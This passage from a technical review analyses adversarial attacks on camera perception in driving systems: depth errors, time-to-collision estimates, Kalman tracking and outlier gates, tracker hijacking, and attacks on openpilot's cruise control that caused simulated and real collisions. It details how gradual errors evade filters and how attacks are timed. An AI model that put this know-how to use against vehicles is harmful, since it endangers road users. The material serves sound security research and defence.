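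The software first has to recognise that the obstacle is stationary, and a wrong closing speed can prevent this. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a stopped car. With the factor of 1.3, the closing speed calculated from the distances is 13 m/s, so the stopped car seems to be driving towards the other at 3 m/s. With the growing error, the calculated closing speed is 6 m/s, so the stopped car seems to be driving in the same direction at 4 m/s. If the system classifies the stopped car as slow traffic, it might not use the speedometer.

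### What the measured errors imply

Cheng et al. and He et al. both measured how depth errors vary with distance. Neither team reported closing speeds, but their results allow a rough calculation.

In Cheng and colleagues' simulated tests, the car was 7 to 35 m away and up to 1 m to either side of the lane's centre. The mean error stayed above 3 m and grew as the car came closer. They show the full curve only as a graph, with a scale marked up to 10 m. The following figures are calculated as if the error rose linearly from 3 m at a distance of 35 m to 10 m at 7 m, and always made the car seem farther away.

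On that assumption, the error grows by 0.25 m for every metre of approach, so the system would estimate a true closing speed of 10 m/s as 7.5 m/s. It would estimate a time to collision of 3.6 s instead of 2.0 s at 20 m, and 2.3 s instead of 0.7 s at 7 m. If the line instead ended at the 16.84 m error from the paper's main test, the system would estimate a closing speed of 5.1 m/s and, at 7 m, a time to collision of 4.7 s.

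This is worse than a constant offset because the range is too long and the closing speed is also too low. The calculation applies to a system that averages the depth over the car. It also smooths out any jumps between frames, because the curve comes from separate images rather than a recording of one approach.

He et al. recorded an SUV driving towards their scratched and clean cameras, and compared the two distance estimates in 2 m steps. The scratches had the most effect when the SUV was between about 15 and 30 m away. In the strongest daytime case, the depth network md4all estimated a distance of about 26 m from the scratched camera's images and 20 m from the clean camera's. At night, the scratches made the SUV seem nearer over the same range, by about 7 m according to the paper.

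The next table is also a calculation. It assumes that the car is closing at 10 m/s and that the error rises linearly from zero at 30 m to a peak at 20 m, then falls linearly to zero at 15 m.

| Part of the approach | Closing speed by day (car seems farther away) | Closing speed at night (car seems nearer) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 20 m | 4 m/s | 17 m/s |
| 20 to 15 m | 22 m/s | −4 m/s (moving away) |

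The true time to collision is 2.0 s in both the day and night cases. By day, the estimate at 20 m would drop from 6.5 s to 1.2 s as the error passed its peak. At night, the estimate would be 0.8 s just before the peak, and then the car would appear to move away.

The exact speeds depend on the assumed curve. The paper also gives a daytime shift of about 4.7 m, and using that instead of 6 m would change the daytime speeds to 5.3 and 19.4 m/s. But any overestimate that grows and then shrinks during an approach makes the closing speed first too low and then too high. One attack could therefore delay a warning and later exaggerate the danger.

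The error can also appear suddenly, because a scratch needs a bright light to have an effect. With the SUV's lights off, the scratched cover changed md4all's average estimate by only 0.1%. If headlights came on at 20 m and shifted the estimate by 7 m within 0.1 s, they would add 70 m/s to the estimated closing speed for that frame. A tracking filter might reject this jump as physically impossible, but the gradual errors in the table look more like real motion.

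Direct 3D detectors can also make distance errors that lead to a wrong closing speed. Scratches made OVM3D overestimate the distance to the SUV, and this overestimate shrank near 27 m and then grew again, which would make the calculated speed wrong.

The errors from both attacks are therefore more like a changing error than a constant factor or offset. The error from Zhou and colleagues' concave lens may be closer to a constant factor, because the lens shrinks a car's image by roughly the same proportion at every distance.

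### Time to collision without a depth map

A car grows in the image as it gets closer, and its rate of growth gives the time to collision without a distance estimate. In the pinhole relation, Z = fH / s, the focal length f and the car's real height H stay the same between frames. If its height in the image grows from s₁ to s₂, then Z₁ / Z₂ = s₂ / s₁. Substituting this into the formula for closing speed gives

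v = Z₂(s₂ / s₁ − 1) / Δt

and dividing Z₂ by v gives

time to collision = Δt / (s₂ / s₁ − 1)

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall appears 71.4 pixels tall at 21 m and 75 pixels tall at 20 m. If the gap shrinks from 21 m to 20 m in 0.1 s, the image grows by 5%, so the time to collision is 0.1 / 0.05 = 2.0 s. The software can calculate this without knowing the focal length, the car's height or its distance. It does need the distance to calculate the closing speed, which *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* expresses as the distance multiplied by the relative growth rate. If an attacked depth map gives 26 m instead of 20 m, the time to collision from image growth remains 2.0 s, but the calculated closing speed is 13 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

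The idea is much older than depth networks. *Event-Aided Time-to-Collision Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2024) traces it to D. N. Lee, who argued that time to collision gives a driver enough information to adjust speed. *Development of a Camera-Based Forward Collision Alert System* describes a warning system that used image growth from a camera instead of radar. *Design and Analysis of an Image-based ACC Controller*, by Seyffarth at BMW, presents a cruise controller that responds to the width of the car ahead in the image and the growth of that width, to reduce the influence of noise in the estimated distance.

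Measuring the growth accurately is difficult. If the software measures 76 pixels instead of 75 in the second frame, the estimated time falls from 2.0 to 1.6 s. If it measures 74, the time rises to 2.8 s. Measuring over the last 0.5 s, during which the car grows from 60 to 75 pixels, narrows this range to 1.9–2.1 s.

Stein and colleagues, in their 2003 cruise control paper, derived bounds on the accuracy of range and closing speed from the geometry of the image. They drove their test vehicle for thousands of miles on highways. The pinhole relation shows why distance makes the task harder. An error of δ pixels in the car's height changes the closing speed by about

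Z²δ / (fHΔt)

A one-pixel error over 0.1 s makes the closing speed wrong by 2.7 m/s at 20 m and 24 m/s at 60 m. A system therefore has to measure the edges of distant cars to a fraction of a pixel, and a later patent application by Stein and colleagues combines several frames to do this.

Researchers have recently tried to improve the measurement. *Toward Deep Representation Learning for Event-Enhanced Visual Autonomous Perception* (2026) trains a network to predict the ratio of an object's heights in two frames, because learning to predict time to collision directly proved hard. Li and colleagues use an event camera, which reports brightness changes at each pixel as they happen, to cover the roughly 100 ms between ordinary frames. Their method needs another system to detect the vehicle first.

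### What could corrupt the growth estimate

A patch that changes only the depth map would not affect this calculation, because the car's outline would grow normally. Drawing the detector's rectangle 10% too tall in every frame would not affect it either, because the ratio of the rectangle's heights between frames would stay the same. Adding a fixed 5-pixel margin would lengthen the estimated time from 2.0 to 2.1 s.

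Changes in the rectangle from frame to frame are more dangerous. Zhang, Zhou and Yin found that most detections survive attacks on depth, but a detection can count as correct even if its edges are several pixels off. In the example, an attack that moved the lower edge up by 1 pixel in each frame would remove more than a quarter of the growth, and moving it up by 4 pixels in each frame would make the car seem to move away. Glare from headlights could also hide the edges or spread beyond them. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested how their attacks affect image growth, so these effects remain possibilities.

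Image growth can also mislead a system without an attack. A car's apparent width changes as it turns, and a licence plate looks smaller at an angle, so a plate turning away can seem to recede. The formula also gives the time until the camera reaches the other car, but the front bumper reaches it first. If the camera is 2 m behind the bumper and the closing speed is 10 m/s, contact comes 0.2 s earlier than the calculated time.

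A system could compare the time to collision calculated from image growth with the one calculated from the depth map. With the daytime scratches in the calculation above, image growth would give 2.0 s just before the peak and the depth map would give 6.5 s, so one of them would clearly be wrong. The comparison would not reveal an error that multiplies every distance by the same factor, because both methods would give 2.0 s even though the depth map put the car 6 m too far away.

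## How much of the error does tracking over time remove?

Driving systems rarely act on a single frame. A tracker links detections of the same car across frames and smooths its estimated range and closing speed, usually with a Kalman filter, which combines a motion prediction with each new measurement. Smoothing removes most of an error that lasts one frame, but patches and scratched lenses cause errors that last much longer, and most of that error remains after filtering.

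### Predict, compare, correct

*Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) describes a simple filter for a lead vehicle. It keeps track of the range and the relative speed, but measures only the range. In each frame, it first predicts the new range by assuming that the speed has not changed:

predicted range = old range − closing speed × Δt

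It then compares this with the measurement. Engineers call the difference the innovation:

innovation = measured range − predicted range

Finally, it corrects both estimates by a share of the innovation:

new range = predicted range + K₁ × innovation

new closing speed = old closing speed − K₂ × innovation

The minus sign is there because a car that is farther away than predicted is probably closing more slowly. K₁ and K₂ are the gains, which the filter calculates from the uncertainty of the prediction and of the measurement. For the range,

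K₁ = prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance)

Suppose the camera measures the range every 0.1 s with a random error of 0.3 m (one standard deviation), and the engineer sets the filter to allow for random accelerations of about 3 m/s². The uncertainty of the prediction then settles at 0.225 m, which gives K₁ = 0.225² / (0.225² + 0.3²) = 0.36. K₂ settles at 0.8 m/s per metre of innovation. The filter reduces the random speed error to 0.6 m/s, from the 4.2 m/s given earlier for simple subtraction.

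Telling the filter to expect noisier measurements lowers the gains, which makes it smoother but slower to react.

### Three errors in the same filter

Suppose a car is 35 m away and closing at 10 m/s when the measured range becomes wrong. The table shows the error in the filter's range and its estimate of the closing speed for three kinds of measurement error. The growing error increases by 0.25 m for every metre of approach, the rate calculated earlier from Cheng and colleagues' results.

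| Error in the measured range | After the first wrong frame | 1 s later | 2 s later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m too far in one frame | +2.2 m, 5.2 m/s | −0.1 m, 10.8 m/s | 0.0 m, 9.9 m/s |
| 6 m too far in every frame | +2.2 m, 5.2 m/s | +6.7 m, 8.5 m/s | +6.0 m, 10.2 m/s |
| Growing by 0.25 m per frame | +0.1 m, 9.8 m/s | +2.7 m, 7.4 m/s | +5.3 m, 7.5 m/s |

The filter damps the one-frame error immediately, and the error is almost gone a second later. The lasting offset eventually appears in full in the filter's range estimate. The estimated closing speed falls to 1.4 m/s in the first 0.3 s, because the filter initially treats the jump in range as motion, and then recovers. If a patch is already working when the system first detects the car, there is no jump, and the track starts 6 m too far away with the right speed.

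The growing error has a more lasting effect on the speed estimate. A measured range that shrinks by 0.75 m per frame matches that of a car closing at 7.5 m/s, so the filter does not correct the error. After 2 s, the car is 15 m away and 1.5 s from a collision, but the filter's estimates put the collision 2.7 s away.

### Rejecting outliers

Many trackers use an outlier gate, which discards any measurement whose innovation is too large. In the example, the innovation should have a standard deviation of √(0.225² + 0.3²) = 0.375 m, so a gate set at, for example, three standard deviations would discard measurements with innovations above about 1.1 m. *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception* (2025) uses such a gate with robots whose cameras are under attack. It also notes that attacked measurements don't follow the bell-shaped error distribution that the standard filter assumes.

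The gate removes the one-frame error completely because 6 m is 16 standard deviations, but it doesn't reduce the growing error, whose largest innovation (the difference between measurement and prediction) is 0.45 m. An error would have to grow faster than about 6 m per second to trigger the gate in this filter.

If the 6 m offset appears suddenly, the gate rejects it at first. The filter then relies on its prediction, which becomes less certain with every frame, so the gate widens. After 19 rejected frames, the gate is wide enough to accept a 6 m innovation, and the estimated range jumps almost all the way to the false value. The gate delays the error by about two seconds, during which the distance to the car ahead shrinks by 20 m. This assumes the car ahead keeps a steady speed. If it brakes, the gate also rejects the measurements that would show it.

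A gate can also keep rejecting correct measurements. In the earlier calculation for scratched lenses by day, the error grows to 4.7 m as the car approaches from 30 to 20 m and disappears by 15 m. The gate accepts the measurements while the error grows, so the filter settles on a closing speed of 5.3 m/s. When the error starts to shrink, the measured range falls much faster than the filter predicts, and the gate rejects it. By the time the car is 15 m away, the measurements are correct again, but the filter estimates 22 m and the gate still rejects them. This calculation leaves out random noise, which could let a measurement through, and a practical tracker might start a new track from the rejected detections.

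### An attack on collision warnings

*Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) tests how far false camera measurements can shift a filter's estimates when the filter also receives correct radar data. The filter estimates the position, speed and acceleration of the car ahead, along the road and across it. The camera and the radar each measure the car's position and speed.

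The attacker knows the filter's settings and can change the camera's measurements but not the radar's. The false distances have to stay between 0 and 75 m and the false speeds between −30 and 30 m/s, since a system might filter out anything less plausible. The attacker sees the current measurement but not future ones, so the attack software predicts them anew in each frame. It then works out the smallest series of changes that would produce the desired warnings and applies only the first change. Before the chosen moment, it also tries to leave the warning light as it was.

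The light is green when the car ahead is not getting closer. When it is getting closer, the light is yellow, or red if the range is below

1.2v + v² / (0.8g)

where v is the closing speed and g is 9.8 m/s². The first term is the distance covered while the driver reacts for 1.2 s, and the second is the distance needed to brake at 0.4 g. At 10 m/s, the light turns red at 24.8 m. The simulated driver starts braking after 1.2 s of red and stops braking after 1.2 s of green or yellow.

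The researchers recorded two situations in the driving simulator CARLA at 20 frames per second. In one, a car travelling at 27 m/s approaches another travelling at 17 m/s. Without an attack, the driver starts braking at a range of 14.57 m and needs only 12.76 m to avoid a collision. The attack replaces the first ten red frames with green, which delays braking by half a second, to a range of 9.58 m, too late to avoid a collision.

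The other situation is safe without the attack. The car ahead is pulling away at 1 m/s, and a third car follows 7 m behind. The attacker wanted 40 frames of red and got 39. The driver then brakes unnecessarily for about two seconds. If the driver behind is distracted and doesn't react, the third car hits the braking car.

The attack worked better when it was prepared in advance. In the false-alarm case, an attack that started only when the red light was due failed in its first three frames, which was enough to prevent the collision. With 1.25 s of preparation, it failed in one frame. In the other case, the unprepared attack failed in one frame out of ten. The researchers also count this attack as a failure, but a single red frame would not have made their simulated driver brake, so the collision would probably still have happened.

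To turn all ten red frames green, the attacker had to be able to change measurements by up to 18 m or 18 m/s. With a limit of 16, only four frames turned green, and with a limit of 14, none did. The correct radar data probably explains much of the need for such large changes. If the filter gives the two sensors similar weight, the camera's speed estimate has to be wrong by about 20 m/s to move the combined estimate by 10 m/s. The growing error in the table above changes the estimated speed by only 2.5 m/s, which would be far too little here. A system without radar would be easier to mislead.

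The false-alarm attack also relied on a sudden change. It raised the car's apparent speed and then dropped it, which pushed the filter's acceleration estimate to about −30 m/s². This is roughly 3 g, far harder than an ordinary car can brake, so a simple limit on acceleration might have exposed the attack.

Ma, Sharp and colleagues took the camera's range from the depth map at the centre of the detected rectangle, which is where a depth attack would enter. But the depth map came from the simulator rather than a network, and the attack changed the resulting numbers directly. They removed outliers from the recordings beforehand and put no gate between the false measurements and the filter. They calculated braking and collisions from recorded drives, so the cars did not respond during the simulation. The study is good evidence that a filter with one correct sensor can still give the wrong warning,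 but it doesn't show that a printed pattern could produce the measurements required.

### How trackers start and drop objects

A tracker also has to decide which objects exist. It usually starts a track only after several detections, so that a single false detection doesn't make the car brake, and drops a track only after a run of misses. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) give recommended settings of 0.2 s of consecutive detections to start a track and 2 s of misses to drop it, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. They add that real systems often use smaller numbers.

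These rules make a low detection rate worse. Suppose a tracker requires three detections in five frames. If the detector finds the car with probability p in each frame, independently of the others, the chance of at least three detections is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Cheng and colleagues' road test found detection rates of 90.7% without the patch and 5.16% with it. The formula gives 99.3% and 0.13% for these rates, so a tracker would pick up the normal car almost immediately and would rarely pick up the patched one in any five frames.

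If the tracker already has a track when the patch starts to work, an occasional detection could be enough to keep the track. With a detection rate of 5.16%, the chance of reaching a limit of 60 misses in a row is only about 4%. Between detections, the tracker would rely on its last estimate of the car's speed. With a limit of five misses, it would drop the track quickly.

In real video, the patch, the light and the viewing angle change little between frames, so detections and misses come in runs rather than independently. If the 66 detections of the patched car fell into a few unbroken runs, the tracker would have started a track in each. Longer runs of misses would also make the tracker more likely to drop an existing track.

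### When a few false frames have a lasting effect

An attack by Jia and colleagues exploits these rules. It hides a car's true rectangle for a few frames and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false rectangle to the existing track, which gives the Kalman filter a false sideways velocity for the car. When the attack stops, the true rectangle is too far from the predicted position to match the track.

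The tracker can then keep the old track for up to 60 frames with no car matched to it, while the real car has no track until the detector has found it in six frames. A parked car could therefore seem to pull out into the road for two seconds, or the tracker could lose a car ahead for 0.2 seconds.

The researchers tested this on 20 dashcam clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, using the detector YOLOv3. In half of the clips, they tried to make a parked car appear to move into the lane, and in the other half, they tried to make a car ahead appear to move out of it. They counted an attack as successful if the car's true rectangle no longer matched any track when the attack ended. Successful attacks took two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames, the success rate was nearly 100%, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the car.

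More smoothing did not help. With one attacked frame, the attack succeeded 30% of the time at one filter setting and 50% of the time at another that gave more weight to the filter's own predictions. Such a filter is probably also slower to correct a false speed estimate.

All of these tests altered recorded video. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) later repeated the attack on the tracker from Baidu's Apollo and measured success rates of only 24.8% with three detectors and 8.3% with a fourth. The car's rectangle often disappeared or didn't move. The higher figures from Jia and colleagues seem to apply when the false rectangle appears as planned, which is difficult to achieve.

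Ma, Wang and colleagues then designed a more reliable version of the attack. It succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests across four trackers, and in 77.5% of tests with a patch printed and stuck to the back of a real car. Apollo's tracker was the most resistant of the four, but the digital attack still succeeded against it 96.9% of the time.

Both attacks move a rectangle across the image and don't change the estimated distance. But they work the same way as the scratched-lens example, where a false speed moved the prediction away from the true range and the gate then rejected correct measurements.

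### Has anyone tracked a physical depth attack?

Nobody seems to have published a test that runs a physical attack on monocular depth through a tracker and measures the resulting range and closing speed. *GRASPTrack* (2025) is one tracker that would suit such a test. It averages each object's depth in a map from Depth Anything v2 and adds this depth and its rate of change to the Kalman filter. It also uses depth to judge whether an object is hidden, and gives new measurements more weight when it is. An attack that made a car seem farther away might therefore also make the filter give the false depth more weight.

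In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a growing error. They designed a camouflage whose effect on bird's-eye-view detectors changes with the viewing angle, so that a car's 3D box drifts as another car drives past. Over three frames, the box moved by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 m. They passed these boxes through two complete pipelines, each with a tracker, a motion predictor and a planner. The planner braked at 3 m/s² or more in 55.3% of cases with one pipeline and 62.2% with the other.

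Shifts of this size would fall within the 1.1 m gate in the example. When the researchers stopped optimising for steady growth, hard braking fell from 57.5% to 26.7% in one pipeline and from 65.0% to 41.7% in the other. This suggests that steady growth matters, but the final shift also fell, from 0.68 to 0.51 m. The researchers added the camouflage to nuScenes images digitally and aimed to make the car seem to cut into the lane, so the results don't show what happens to the range of a car straight ahead.

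In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) showed with real drones that a false distance can survive tracking. A drone that follows a person often judges distance by the size of the box its tracker draws around them. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that made this box shrink, so the drone flew closer. When they knew the tracking network, the drone came within reach in every trial. They also caught or crashed commercial drones whose software they did not know. These drones don't use a depth map, and their control rules are simpler than a car's.

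Two other recent studies tested sustained attacks. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Kalman filter could compensate for an attack that altered every frame of a simulated drive and filled the image with false detections. They scored four trackers on how well each one found objects and kept track of their identities. With YOLOv3 as the detector, the attack lowered the scores from 53–56 out of 100 to 15–17. It had little effect on the trackers in the first few frames, when there were few false detections.

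In *RACF*, Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026) varied how long an attack lasted on a small test car that had to brake for a stop sign. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials when a patch hid the sign for 0.5 s, 90% at 1 s and 100% at 3 s. In separate tests, they added errors directly to the distance from the car's depth camera and tried to correct it. Under the strongest corruption, a method that used earlier readings and also checked the camera against LiDAR had about 35% less error than the best method that only made forecasts from earlier readings.

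## What happens when adaptive cruise control is given a wrong distance to the car ahead?

Adaptive cruise control holds the driver's set speed when the road ahead is clear and keeps a safe gap behind slower traffic. If it overestimates the distance to the car ahead, it may speed up towards that car or brake too late. The outcome depends on the size of the error relative to the target gap and on how the error changes as the two cars get closer.

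All the experiments below use openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, which controls the speed and steering of ordinary cars. Its neural network, Supercombo, outputs the lead vehicle's distance, speed and acceleration directly from the camera images, without using a depth map. It also outputs a confidence score from 0 to 1 that there is a lead vehicle. The experiments therefore show how a cruise controller responds to a wrong distance, but not whether an attack on a depth map could produce the same error.

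### From distance to acceleration

Guo, Dipalma and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Attack on DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, a 2021 workshop paper, give the rule for the desired gap in openpilot 0.8.3. If v is the car's own speed and u the lead vehicle's speed, both in metres per second, then

desired gap = 1.8v + 1.8(v − u) + (v² − u²) / (2g) + 4

where g is 9.81 m/s². The first term is the distance the car covers in 1.8 s. The next two add room when the car is faster than the lead vehicle, and the last leaves 4 m between them when both have stopped. At 20 m/s behind a lead vehicle at the same speed, the desired gap is 40 m. If the lead vehicle is doing only 15 m/s, it is 58 m.

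A planner then works out an acceleration that brings the car smoothly to the lead vehicle's speed at the desired gap. An error can affect this calculation through both the estimated distance and the estimated closing speed. Suppose the estimated distance is too long and the estimated closing speed is 3.75 m/s instead of 5 m/s, as with the growing error described earlier. The desired gap falls from 58 to 54 m, so the car appears to have more room than it does and to need less than it should. However, Supercombo predicts the lead vehicle's speed separately from its distance, so one estimate can be wrong without the other.

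Below the set speed, the car accelerates in two cases. It accelerates if confidence in the lead vehicle is below 0.5, because openpilot then ignores that vehicle. It also accelerates if the estimated distance exceeds the desired gap by at least about a quarter of the estimate, a margin that Guo and colleagues attribute to how openpilot combines camera and radar. For a distance error to make a car already at its desired gap accelerate, the estimate would therefore have to be about a third too long, such as 53 m instead of 40 m at 20 m/s.

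The planner also limits how hard the car can accelerate. In a later version, *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner* sets the maximum at 1.6 m/s² from a standstill, 1.2 m/s² at 10 m/s and 0.8 m/s² at 25 m/s. The firmware separately blocks any command outside the range from −3.5 to 2 m/s². According to comma.ai's documentation page *Safety*, such limits follow an international standard and are meant to give the driver time to react.

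These limits delay a collision but don't prevent it. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m apart, and an attack makes the road ahead look empty. If the driver has set the cruise control to 25 m/s, the car reaches the lead vehicle in about 11 s. At a set speed of 21 m/s, this takes about 40 s. At 20 m/s, the car never reaches the lead vehicle unless that vehicle slows down.

### A patch on the back of a truck

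Guo and colleagues put a patch that could pass for an advertisement on the back of a box truck in the CARLA simulator and had openpilot follow the truck. They designed the patch to lower the network's confidence and increase its distance estimate at true distances of up to 20 m, in varied weather and against varied backgrounds.

In one reported drive, a car and the truck ahead of it both start at about 40 mph (18 m/s), and the car's cruise control is set to 45 mph. The truck begins slowing to a stop after 5 s. Without the patch, the car also slows and stops about 4 m behind the truck. With the patch, the car slows normally until 17 s, when it is 22.5 m from the truck and the patch starts to work. The car begins to accelerate at 19.5 s and hits the truck at 26.6 s.

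The wrong distance mattered most when the attack failed to keep the truck hidden from the network. Between 22.5 and 24.5 s, the network detected the truck again and the car started to slow down, but it braked only gently because the estimated distance was still far too long. The researchers attacked detection as well as distance because the planner limits acceleration while it has a lead vehicle.

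The truck's braking also helped the attacker, because the desired gap is shorter at lower speeds. At a steady 40 mph the gap is 36 m, well beyond the range at which the patch worked. At 20 mph the gap is only 20 m, so an estimate of 27 m is enough to make the car accelerate.

The conference version, *Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Guo, Sato and colleagues, 2023), reports the same unsafe acceleration and rear-end collision. The workshop paper describes its results as early, gives no collision rate and doesn't mention a simulated radar, which openpilot's standard CARLA setup lacks. The study is good evidence that one pattern can affect enough consecutive frames to cause a crash, but it doesn't show how often that would happen or whether a working radar would prevent it.

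### An attack that waits for a dangerous moment

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on openpilot 0.8.9 that digitally changes its camera images while it is driving. The attack software waits until the car is moving faster than the lead vehicle and would cover the distance between them in less than a safety limit of, for example, 2 to 3 s. Acceleration is most likely to cause a crash at that point.

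The software then alters the pixels inside the lead vehicle's rectangle that most affect the estimated distance. A new image arrives every 50 ms, which is too little time to design a pattern from scratch, so the software keeps the previous pattern, moves and enlarges it with the vehicle, and improves it a little in each frame. It raises the estimated distance gradually because a sudden jump could trigger an outlier check like those described earlier.

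In the CARLA simulator, the car started at 60 mph, 75 m behind a lead vehicle driving at 35 to 50 mph. The researchers compared four attacks in 1,000 runs each and counted a run as a success if the car hit the lead vehicle. No driver, emergency braking or firmware check could intervene.

| Change to the image | Timing | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern improved from frame to frame | Dangerous moments | 100% |
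| Auto-PGD, a standard attack, with at most 5 steps per frame | Dangerous moments | 53.4% |
| Random noise | Dangerous moments | 0.7% |
| Pattern improved from frame to frame | Random start, lasting 0.5 to 2.5 s | 3.5% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the first and last rows that timing is critical. It probably is, but the comparison exaggerates its importance because the random attacks were so short. A car that starts at the lead vehicle's speed and accelerates at 2 m/s², the most the firmware allows, closes only 6 m in 2.5 s, while the desired gap at 35 mph is 32 m. A short attack could therefore cause a collision only by delaying the braking of a car that was already closing fast. Random attacks that lasted as long as the timed ones would have been a fairer test.

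The team also measured the distance error on a real Lexus running openpilot. With the Lexus parked 10 to 50 m behind another car, the attack added an average of 16.2 m to the estimated distance. On the road, they ran two copies of the network side by side and attacked only one, and the average error was 15.3 m. They don't give a matching error for the lead vehicle's speed, although the planner uses both distance and speed.

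For a complete test, the researchers built a dummy car from plastic pipe, stuck a photograph of a car's rear on it and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 m with its cruise control set to 28 mph. Without the attack, it slowed to about 5 mph and followed the dummy. With the attack, it hit the dummy, although emergency braking was active. The researchers don't say how many times they repeated the test, but it is still stronger evidence than the simulations because a real car acted on the false distance.

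Two further simulations included some protection. One added a radar, and combining it with the camera reduced the distance error but did not prevent the collision. The researchers give no collision rate for this test. The other added the firmware check and a simulated driver, and tested different emergency braking setups. The attack still caused collisions in 82.6% of runs when emergency braking was off or used the same altered images, and in 48.7% when emergency braking had its own camera. The firmware check can do little here because a car can hit the one ahead without its acceleration ever exceeding 2 m/s².

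### How the error depends on distance

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far several attacks shift Supercombo's distance estimates. The tests used comma2k19, a set of recorded highway drives on which Zhou and colleagues had also tested their attack. The attacks altered the image only around the lead vehicle. The table shows the average error in metres relative to the network's estimate for the unaltered image.

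| True distance | Zhou's attack, Zhou's test | Zhou's attack, Chen's test | Auto-PGD, Chen's test | Random noise, Chen's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 18.65 | 29.62 | 34.45 | 0.30 |
| 20–40 m | 16.15 | 6.73 | 8.43 | 0.01 |
| 40–60 m | 14.52 | 6.42 | 8.11 | 0.03 |
| 60–80 m | 8.65 | 6.83 | 8.49 | 0.14 |

Both teams found the largest errors within 20 m, probably because a nearby car fills more of the image and gives the attacker more pixels to change. The two tests of the same attack differ by a factor of more than two between 20 and 60 m, and neither paper explains why, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

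On recorded video, Auto-PGD was stronger than Zhou's attack, but it was weaker in the CARLA runs. This is probably because the CARLA runs allowed only five steps per frame, while an attacker can take as long as needed on recorded video.

Chen, Wang and colleagues then tried several defences. The next table gives the average error in metres under Auto-PGD. Negative values mean the lead vehicle seemed closer than it was.

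| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Median blur | 25.57 | 6.65 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
| Fewer colour levels | 28.87 | 7.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Random changes such as resizing and padding | 5.04 | −0.20 | −11.56 | −21.25 |
| Retraining on a mix of attacks | 5.84 | 2.91 | 3.42 | 1.47 |
| Image repair with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −1.05 | −3.90 | −3.77 |

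Blurring and reducing the number of colours helped mainly beyond 40 m, where the error matters least. This fits the driving simulations by Zhou and colleagues, who tested both methods, as well as image compression and added noise. Their attack still caused a crash every time at every setting that left normal driving safe.

Random resizing and padding removed most of the close-range error but made distant cars seem much too close. The long-range error appeared even when the image contained only weak noise, so the defence itself caused it. At 30 m/s, openpilot's desired gap is 58 m, so it would brake unnecessarily if a car 70 m ahead seemed to be 49 m away.

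The diffusion model, a network that generates images and can also restore damaged ones, took 1 to 2 s per image, which is far too slow for a system that receives 20 images a second. Retraining adds no delay while driving and gave the most consistent results in the table. The exception was an error of −43 m under random noise when the car ahead was 60 to 80 m away. The retrained network's error at that range was below 2 m under each of the other three attacks, so the −43 m figure may be a mistake, although the researchers treat it as real.

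Even the best defences left an error of about 5 m at close range, which is more than the 4 m that openpilot 0.8.3 leaves when it stops behind another car. Individual errors can also be larger than the averages, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The study measured only the network's estimates, so it doesn't show how the car would have driven.

### When the error changes the acceleration

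The following calculations use the desired-gap rule from version 0.8.3 to work out which errors matter. They leave out the margin for combining camera and radar, so they apply to a system that relies on the camera alone.

When the lead car is far away, adaptive cruise control holds the set speed. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the desired gap is 40 m, estimating the distance as 115 m instead of 100 m makes no difference, because both are well beyond that gap. A car already at its set speed won't accelerate whatever the estimated distance, but a wrong estimate can still keep it from braking.

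While the car is closing in, an overestimate delays braking. At 60 mph behind a car doing 35 mph, the desired gap is 97 m. If the estimate is always 15 m too long, openpilot starts to respond at a true gap of 82 m, then slows as it normally would but 15 m closer to the lead vehicle. It ends up following at 17 m instead of 32 m.

A constant offset that makes the car ahead seem farther away shortens the real gap but doesn't necessarily cause a crash. It becomes dangerous when traffic slows, because the desired gap shrinks with speed while the offset stays the same. At 20 m/s, a 10 m offset makes the car follow at 30 m instead of 40 m. If the car ahead then brakes gently to a stop, the real gap would reach zero at about 3.3 m/s. Overestimating the distance by a constant factor is less dangerous, because the real gap stays proportional to the desired gap. A factor of 1.3 leaves 31 m at 20 m/s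 and 3 m at a standstill.

The worst error is one that grows as the car approaches the vehicle ahead, because the estimated distance may never fall to the desired gap. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested such an error in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, using openpilot 0.9.7 in the simulator MetaDrive. They added the error directly to the network's distance estimate, without using a patch. The added distance was 10 m when the lead vehicle was within 80 m, 15 m within 25 m and 38 m within 20 m.

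Without an attack, openpilot stayed about 26 m behind a car driving at 30 mph. With these errors, the estimated distance never drops below 35 m, however close the cars get. Because the estimate is always larger than the normal following distance, openpilot keeps closing in on the car ahead.

All 120 of these runs ended in an accident when no safety feature could intervene. The car hit the lead vehicle in 82.5% of them. In the rest, it left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it, for example after taking a curve too fast. At a range of about 2 m, openpilot also stopped detecting the lead vehicle and accelerated.

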